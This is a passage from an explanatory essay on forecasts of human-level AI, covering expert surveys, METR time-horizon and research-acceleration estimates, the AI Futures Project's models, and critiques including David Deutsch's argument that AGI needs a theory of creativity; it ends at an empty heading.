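The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than either question alone. Pooling can't cause this by itself, so it must come mainly from the switch to the median, which is unaffected by how extreme the most doubtful respondents are. The late dates in these surveys thus depend heavily on the choice of statistic, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better one.

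Adamczewski is much more confident about showing the range of opinion. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If the other 85% hold different views, the result could be wrong however well the questions are written. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 and described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. They also compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%.

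Most of these traits had little connection with HLMI dates. Region was the exception, but a 16% shortfall in a group whose dates differ by 11 years would shift the average by less than two years (16% of 11), and probably by much less.

These checks cover only traits visible from outside. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey. That would mostly distort the answers about risk, but it could also make the dates too early if the same people expect slow progress. But only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample.

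Other groups often give dates similar to those of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues note that in 2023 the median date was 2039 on Metaculus and 2043 for Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. Both are within eight years of the survey's HLMI date, even though the milestones differ. The gap was far larger between AI researchers asked about occupations and those asked about tasks.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier median, 2030, from a survey open to anyone interested. The survey defined HLMI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Because both the definition and the sample changed, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the earlier date. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions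 about 2025 as those who expected it later.

Differences between professions in LEAP were small, but the panel included too few staff from the leading AI companies to show whether their views differ from those of other experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading companies. The survey of Anthropic's staff suggests that views at these companies do differ, at least from the public's.

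### LEAP's three scenarios

The average LEAP expert gave 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, in answer to a disputed question. The panelists read three scenarios, called slow, moderate and rapid, and predicted what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched reality.

A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 16% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%. Another panelist could give the same answer while being certain that progress will be borderline and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid.

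Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. A panelist who expected AI to stall had no scenario to match, and calling this much progress "slow" may have made faster progress seem normal. A member of the institute's team replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This answers the complaint about the missing option but doesn't address the label.

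The institute accepted the point about vote shares. On November 25, 2025, it corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It made the same change in its full report. The correction can't fix the answers, because nobody knows how many panelists read the question as intended. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

Either reading of the question supports the broader finding that the panel expects much less of AI than the heads of AI companies do. Panelists who misread the question gave their own probability of rapid progress, and 23% is low. Those who read it correctly may have had an even lower probability in mind, as in the example of 16%. Other LEAP questions, which don't rely on anyone's later judgment, support this finding too. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while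 Amodei had warned that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years.

LEAP's later question about AGI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but the experts answered it with probabilities. Their dates may be slightly later than the dates they would give for the technology itself, because the panel can agree that AGI exists only after it has been built.

### What remains when the wording is the same

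The researchers who were asked for the year by which HLMI has even odds of arriving all read the same definition and answered in the same format. In Adamczewski's figures, the middle 70% of their answers still range from 7 to 50 years away, or from 2030 to 2073.

By a rough calculation, answers to a single wording differ from each other by more than a change of wording shifts them. The answers range from a few years to centuries, so ratios are more useful than differences. The wait for HLMI doubles when respondents give probabilities instead of years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks multiplies the median answer by 3.5. Among the middle 70% of answers to a single wording, the longest wait is about 7 times the shortest for HLMI, and 10 times for FAOL (200 years against 20).

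If the waits are roughly bell-shaped on a base-2 log scale, and if the doubling also applies to full automation of labor (FAOL), the variance among people who answered the same question averages about 2.2. The choice between years and probabilities adds about 0.25, and the choice between tasks and occupations adds about 0.8. Wording would then account for about a third of the total variance, and differences between respondents for the rest.

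Two-thirds probably overstates the real disagreement about AI. Respondents can read the same words differently. One might take "every task" to mean every office task, for example. Many had thought little about the subject and might have given another date a week later. Adamczewski notes that because the answers are so sensitive to wording, a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

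But people who have thought hard about AI disagree too. Murphy and colleagues found disagreement among LEAP's experts, and Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed after a long debate. A shared definition would remove many of the dates in the next century, but some researchers would still expect human-level AI around 2030 and others in the 2070s.

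## The case for arrival within years and the case for decades

Forecasts of human-level AI by about 2030 mostly extend trends in programming and AI research, where machines have improved fastest. Deutsch and Brooks argue against such forecasts, as Hofstadter once did. People who expect human-level AI to take decades doubt that the trends will last, or that success at programming will carry over to everything else. Others take a middle view: they expect AI to keep improving quickly while society changes much more slowly.

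### Extending the trend in time horizons

Many forecasts of early arrival start from METR's time horizons. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR first built the measure to cover both GPT-2, which could barely manage a coherent paragraph, and 2025 models that could write complex programs in one go. METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours. It rated each task by how long a human expert takes, and it reports a model's horizons as the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

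The horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that rate holds, a forecaster can work out when the horizon will reach any given length:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR estimated the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the target is a year of human work, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach the target in 37 months, in June 2029.

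The table shows how the date changes with a slower doubling time or a longer target.

| Doubling time | One year of work | Three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | May 2031 |

The doubling time may change. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a year of work around June 2028. Mathematically, it would become infinite about fifteen months later, because infinitely many of these shrinking doublings would take a total of 40 months. A few data points aren't enough to distinguish this curve from one with a constant doubling time, yet the two soon give very different forecasts.

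The extrapolation depends most on the assumption that success on test tasks carries over to real work of the same length. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't, because test designers prefer tasks that a computer can score and real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this. In October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is double the share in March but far from reliable. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have begun to address the problem with a new test that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. They report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

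### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses a model to forecast dates from AI's coding ability. The model first estimates when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It then simulates how much faster AI research would go, and when AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

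The model originally relied on time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, largely because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. In the table above, those two changes move the date from May 2031 to June 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

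By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures. Of these, the group prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate.

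Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The weak point is the current uplift, which is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure. It comes from a METR study that people who relied on AI may have avoided joining. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.04 moves the arrival date to the spring of 2030, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

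The other new measure is the leading company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many test scores. The group extends that trend to the revenue it would expect a company with an Automated Coder to earn. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But the forecasters chose the inputs to all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

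### Why faster AI research would shorten the path

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. An AI that does some of this work helps to produce a better AI, which can do more of it. Suppose human-level AI would take six more years at the pace of research without AI's help. At twice that pace, it would take three years. If progress keeps accelerating, so that the first year brings two years' worth of progress and the second brings four, it would take two years.

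Whether the pace of progress keeps rising depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to suppose that AI already did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive, but the groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that good at research, and much less about what would follow if it did.

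### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

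The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. So far AI has mostly assisted human researchers, but there are some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

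Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledged. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic's staff told METR in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

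Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and was not confident in that finding. A small experiment points in the same direction as the main estimate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup on a single task relative to using an older AI, not to working without AI.

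Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 and recorded when each produced a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

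The group now expects this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Its members give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These dates rely heavily on METR's estimate. Although the November forecasts use several methods, most depend on that estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so one mistake could shift many of them together. The forecasters also couldn't confidently explain why their model had missed the acceleration, which is a reason for caution about its next prediction. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

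### Patel's argument from mathematics

The progress in mathematics that helped change Patel's mind took about three years. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they struggled with high-school competitions, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. During 2026 they went from open problems that perhaps nobody had seriously tried to one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

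The philosopher Toby Ord sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable for the theory it leads to. An AI company mainly wants to know which change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can find out by running the experiment. Patel compares this work to the mathematics AI already does well, which rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields.

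The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, is Patel's main example. Its inventors published it in 2017, but many researchers had already studied attention, the mechanism at its center. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. On this view, a machine with knowledge of the literature and no need for rest might find many such ideas. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

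The argument holds only if AI research is as easy to check as Patel thinks and the resulting systems can become expert in fields where success is hard to check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. The 2030 date therefore depends on AI researchers, human or automated, developing the missing abilities.

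In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the inference that AI able to do research could also do everything else. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well, but a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics would not get rich. Hanson suspects that intelligence consists largely of many particular skills, not a few general ways of learning. If so, developers will have to automate the economy one area at a time. He adds that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to rise if AI made programmers much more productive. This evidence is weaker if AI is replacing programmers instead of helping them.

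### Erdil on computing power

Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, thinks AI progress needs more than better ideas. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that the major advances since about 2012 came with enormous increases in training compute. Companies can't keep multiplying compute at the same rate for long, because each step takes more money, chips and electricity. AI still lacked several abilities that human workers have, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected those abilities to require much more growth in compute.

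They also doubted that automated researchers could speed up progress without far more computing power for experiments. If a project takes equal time to think through and to test, and AI makes only the thinking ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

Erdil's case depends most on researchers being unable to get around this limit, for example by learning more from smaller experiments. METR found no shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against Erdil in the short run. But METR looked only a year ahead, and a limit that starts to matter in 2029 would still support a date of 2040. Full automation also includes physical work, which a superhuman AI researcher would not do by itself.

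### Why LEAP's experts give later dates

LEAP's experts could reasonably give a late date even if they expect rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate, such as teaching or management, could delay AGI for years. The typical expert's date of 2050 therefore depends heavily on how long the hardest occupations take to automate.

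The experts' forecasts about time horizons suggest that they also expected the trend to slow. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April 2026, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means a doubling about every seven months. The median date for reaching eight hours was the middle of 2030, which would mean a doubling only about every three years after 2026. Some experts may have taken the question's "8 hours or more" to include projects lasting weeks, which would justify a later date. The near-term forecast was too low in any case, since METR's result for Mythos Preview almost reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed.

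Participants in METR's 2025 survey wrote of similar doubts. One expected developers to train models for a fixed set of tests, perhaps unintentionally, which would raise scores without adding broadly useful skills. Another thought that a leading test of AI research missed novelty and open-ended planning. Both assumed that hard-to-check results would remain a serious obstacle. METR's staff recently found some support for this when they asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

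### Fast machines in slow organizations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the middle view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. In their view, how soon AI affects everyday life will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the machines can do.

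Adopting AI could take a long time. Even if a hospital had a system that diagnosed patients better than its doctors, it would have to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Other hospitals would have to do the same, and some would wait to see how the first ones fared. Brooks also emphasizes the gap between a working machine and its widespread use.

This argument is compatible with an early date for human-level AI. If such a system existed in 2030, most jobs could still look much the same in 2035, and a forecast that machines would be able to do the work by 2030 would still have been right. The argument does count against forecasts that the economy will be transformed soon after the first capable system appears. That objection depends mainly on the assumption that existing organizations will control the pace of change. New companies that rely on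 AI from the start could avoid much of the delay, at least in industries where customers can switch easily and the law allows it.

### Commercial interests

Some people who predict early arrival profit if others believe them. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors will pay more for an AI company if they think its products will soon do most office work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

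These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, especially where a company has redacted it, but they don't show that a forecast is wrong. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal results, so the people with the most to gain are often also the best informed. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favor. Commercial interests also don't reliably predict a person's forecast. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, yet expects full automation about a decade after the company's head, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI.

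## Deutsch: no general intelligence without a theory of creativity

David Deutsch disagrees with forecasters who expect human-level AI by about 2030. They treat longer programming tasks and faster AI research as steps toward it, while he thinks these lead to something else. He gave his reasons in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and then in the Aeon essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. By AGI he means a program that can create new explanations. He thinks such a program would be a person, with a person's rights.

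### From universal computers to creativity

Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and an ordinary laptop comes close to being one. In the 1980s Deutsch used quantum theory to prove that a universal computer can emulate the behavior of any physical object to any desired precision. Brains are physical objects, so some program can do everything a brain does, including think. He therefore rejects the idea that thought needs a soul, and he doubts that it depends on exotic physics that computers lack.

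The proof doesn't show which program can think. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs that are just 1,000 bits long, which is far too many to try. A program that thinks is presumably much longer. The podcaster Joseph Walker hosted Deutsch and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said there that the main thing a universal computer lacks is knowledge, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program.

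Deutsch argues that the program must create explanatory knowledge, meaning accounts of why things are as they are. One of his examples is the calendar. On thousands of days he saw a year that began with 19, and then one day it began with 20. He was not surprised, because he knew how people number years. Someone who only extended the pattern would have expected 19 again. A statistical program trained on more than calendars could also avoid the mistake, since it could learn how counting works. So the example shows that one narrow set of data isn't enough, which is a weaker claim than the one Deutsch makes.

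He takes his account of how people find explanations from the philosopher Karl Popper. People can't read a theory off their observations. They guess (Popper's word is conjecture), look for errors in the guess and try to improve on it. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this even to imitation. A prehistoric child who watched an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling had to guess what the adult was trying to do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, can't supply the guess:

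P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is how probable a hypothesis seemed beforehand, and P(H | E) is how probable it should seem after the evidence E. If the child has thought only of "decorating the wood" and "making a handle", the formula can shift belief between them, but it can't add "making a fire", because a hypothesis the child has never thought of has no P(H) to revise.

Statisticians have answered this by starting with every possible hypothesis. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method that includes every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and any practical version has to pick a few promising candidates from an enormous number. Deutsch's claim is roughly that nobody understands how people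 do this so quickly.

Programmers normally begin by specifying what a program should output for each input. A temperature converter, for example, must turn 100 degrees Celsius into 212 degrees Fahrenheit. According to *Creative Blocks*, creativity is the one attribute of a program that nobody can specify in this way. Suppose a programmer wants a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. The programmer couldn't list the acceptable answers without finding them first, so the program's answer wouldn't be new.

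This step is weaker than it looks, because people can often recognize an answer that they couldn't have produced. For example, the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no human wrote. Deutsch's point holds up better for explanations, since many bad ones fit the facts. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons by this standard, while a myth about a grieving goddess is a bad one, because a different goddess with a different grievance would account for winter equally well. Nobody has software that can generally tell good explanations from bad ones, and doing so seems to take much of the understanding that the programmer was trying to create.

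Deutsch concludes that nobody can program an AGI until someone explains how creativity works, and that better performance at other tasks brings this no closer. In the 2012 essay he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He later used the example of chess programs, saying that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could instead play for the most interesting position, invent a new game, or refuse to play. The restriction that improves a chess program therefore also stops it from being general. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk Deutsch gave at Cambridge, describes AI, considered as a computer program, as the opposite of AGI.

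Chess programs support Deutsch's argument better than LLMs do. A single LLM can translate, write software and prove theorems, so its developers have not been making it narrower. Deutsch could answer that this breadth doesn't matter if the model only applies knowledge that people have already created. His argument would then depend on whether LLMs create any knowledge themselves, which the comparison with chess programs doesn't settle.

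Deutsch's AGI is also a different threshold from those in the surveys. A machine with no creativity might do 95% of today's occupations, and so meet Muehlhauser's definition of human-level AI, but Deutsch doubts that it could do everything. In a January 2022 interview, *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him whether a neural network trained on financial history could make a trillion dollars. Deutsch allowed that it might make some profit from trades that others had missed, but said that most economic value comes from new ideas, such as realizing that people would want a smartphone. If he is right, a machine would have to be creative to do every task better than people, as HLMI requires, but not to do most office work. He could therefore be right about AGI without giving any reason to doubt the forecasts about office work.

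### A single missing idea

Deutsch's argument doesn't give a date for AGI. "Creative Blocks" also includes a reason to think it might be close. People can create explanations and apes can't, so Deutsch reasons that the information responsible must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The answer therefore "cannot be all that difficult". Like people who think AGI is imminent, he thinks only a single idea may be missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

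The genetic argument covers only the difference between people and apes. If thinking needs four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the difference in DNA accounts for only the fourth, but a programmer would have to supply all four. Deutsch told Patel that the inborn program that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through unfamiliar trees is far more sophisticated than anything in robotics. He doesn't count this as creativity, however, and he guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If that guess is right, the shared ingredients are less important than they seem.

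The small difference in DNA can't show whether Deutsch is right, because it also fits a rival theory, that people simply have more of what apes have. A few genetic changes could make a brain larger without making it work in a new way. If so, that would encourage people who hope to reach AGI by building bigger LLMs. In Deutsch's account, by contrast, creativity came first, early humans used it to learn one another's customs, and the value of those customs then drove the growth in memory.

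### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

Deutsch has a second argument, also taken from Popper. A society's future depends on what its members discover, and nobody can know a discovery before it is made, because knowing it would mean having already made it. So nobody can foresee the parts of a society's future that depend on new knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can yet know. Astronomers can predict the Sun's future billions of years ahead. But when Deutsch was asked in Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast episode from September 2025, where humanity would be in a few million years, he replied that he couldn't foretell that one year ahead.

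Deutsch gave Pinker an example. Nobody in 1900 who was asked how the world would make plenty of electricity in 2000 would have suggested the uranium atom, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and had hardly begun to study uranium. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

The example shows that nobody can describe a discovery in advance, but it leaves open whether anyone can say when one will come. A patent office can forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions in them. Popper's argument relies on a contradiction, because anyone who described tomorrow's theory in full would already have it today. Someone can say without contradiction that a theory of creativity has a 20% chance of appearing by 2040, because saying so doesn't require having the theory.

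Timing is still hard to judge when the content is unknown. People who need one more idea can't measure how far away it is, as they can with a half-built bridge. Suppose that the missing idea has the same chance, *h*, of turning up in any given year. The chance that it turns up within *t* years is then

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ

and the forecast depends entirely on *h*.

| Yearly chance of the discovery | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2100 |
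|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 52% |
| 3% | 26% | 90% |

Deutsch's argument doesn't favor one row over another. He wouldn't choose a row, because he follows Popper in denying that there is any test of whether an explanation is probably true. In the 2025 interview he had no estimate, and said he wished for some theoretical progress toward AGI that would at least let him estimate whether the rest would be slow or fast. A philosopher can consistently hold this position, but a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2036 has to act as if some rows were more likely than others. Forecasting from past discoveries is more modest than prophecy, and it gives the government a rough basis for choosing.

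Deutsch makes forecasts of this modest kind too. He told Pinker he was sure AGI would come one day. In the podcast, he said he couldn't see a year ahead, then immediately predicted that if humanity lasts a million years without its culture becoming static, it will have spread through the galaxy but not the surrounding cluster of galaxies. Much of that depends on knowledge nobody has yet, so he evidently thinks some broad claims about the growth of knowledge are reasonable.

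If the argument does rule out predicting dates, it counts against "not soon" as much as against "soon". Deutsch usually avoids this problem by saying that he sees no sign of AGI, which describes the present. It becomes a forecast only if we assume that signs would appear well in advance. By his account the sign would be a new theory, which could be published next month, and the program might follow quickly if the answer really isn't all that difficult. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. So if AGI requires a theory that doesn't exist in December 2026, its absence would make arrival in 2027 very unlikely but would be much weaker evidence against arrival in 2035.

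"Creative Blocks" gives one reason to expect a long wait. Deutsch says that progress depends on Popper's theory of knowledge, and that few people know it, let alone understand it well enough to apply it. This reason depends on what AI researchers read and believe, which could change within a few years. It also matters only if they need a theory at all.

### Evolution had no theory either

Evolution produced creative minds without any theory of creativity, by keeping the variations that happened to help organisms reproduce. Developers of LLMs work in a somewhat similar way. They write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to reduce the model's errors, and they can't fully explain the resulting program. If training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to program, it might produce creativity too. Deutsch's inference that nobody can build a creative machine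 because nobody understands creativity would then fail.

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch asked whether programmers could get an AGI to evolve from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He wrote that if they succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to reach that result without causing vast suffering on the way. He added that nobody knows how to stop the creatures from ending up in a static culture that suppresses every new idea.

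Both worries come from his unusual account of human origins. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped people learn the customs of their group, and that they used it for little else for hundreds of thousands of years. Groups punished anyone who deviated, until nobody wanted to. Patel asked why the programmers couldn't stop the simulation when a general intelligence appeared. Deutsch answered that there would be no clear moment to stop, because the creatures would be suffering, and using real creativity to copy one another, long before they did anything an observer would notice.

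This is an argument against running the experiment, but a forecast of arrival dates would need an argument that the experiment would fail. A company could still go ahead if it didn't share Deutsch's moral view or didn't realize that its training process resembled the experiment. His account of human history also makes it harder to be sure that a machine is not creative. If whole populations had creativity for hundreds of thousands of years and invented almost nothing, then a program's failure to invent anything doesn't prove that it lacks creativity.

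Deutsch objects more directly to the way developers train programs toward objectives they can test, and says anyone who wants an AGI will have to give this up. He sees thinking as a search through possible ideas with no fixed target, in which the thinker revises the objectives along the way. In the 2025 podcast, he gave the example of a gardener, who works out what the garden should be while working on it. He says rewards from outside would be "poison" to an AGI, as they are to human creativity.

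Pinker pressed him on a similar point, asking why a machine free to think about anything couldn't keep a goal that people had set. Deutsch replied that a creative machine looking for new sources of electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that to do so it would need values it could change. But the machine could change its mind about steam and still keep the goal of finding new sources of electricity, so the example shows only that a creative machine must be able to revise its intermediate goals. It leaves open whether the final goal can stay fixed.

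Evolution is also a problem for the objection to training. It selected only for successful reproduction, yet it produced people who write operas and take vows of celibacy, so a fixed criterion during the search doesn't guarantee a fixed goal in the result. Deutsch could correctly reply that evolution never tested anyone for intelligence, and that creativity appeared as a by-product of something else. But this helps his critics, because LLM developers don't have to test for creativity either. They train a model to predict human writing, which is easier if the model has some grasp of what the writer was trying to do. In Deutsch's theory, creativity first evolved for guessing what other people are trying to do.

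Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, touched on a weakness in the comparison when he interviewed Deutsch for the podcast. A person who grasps the explanation of a behavior needs only a few examples to learn it. LLMs learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. With that many examples, a model may get by on patterns where a child with three examples has to understand. Training might therefore never force a model to become creative, even though it rewards much the same results.

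Söderström also argued that the simplest explanation for AI models' abilities is that they do what people do. Developers copied a simplified version of the brain's neurons, and the models now produce what looks like the work of intelligent people. Deutsch disagreed, saying that much of what people do with their brains doesn't create knowledge. Adding 357 to 753, for example, is mindless. A machine that matches people at such tasks may have nothing in common with them when they think.

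Deutsch's objection to training is strongest where nobody can score the result. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026) gives an example of how long confirmation can take. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes around the Sun, and critics answered that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. Nobody measured that shift until 1838. Astronomers had accepted the theory long before then, so they must have had some other way to judge it. A training process that rewards only confirmed results would have given no reward for the theory for 2,000 years. In mathematics, software can check a proof at once, which may be why AI's discoveries have come fastest there. But developers can also train models on human judgments of quality, and nobody has shown that this will always fail for explanations.

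### What would change his mind

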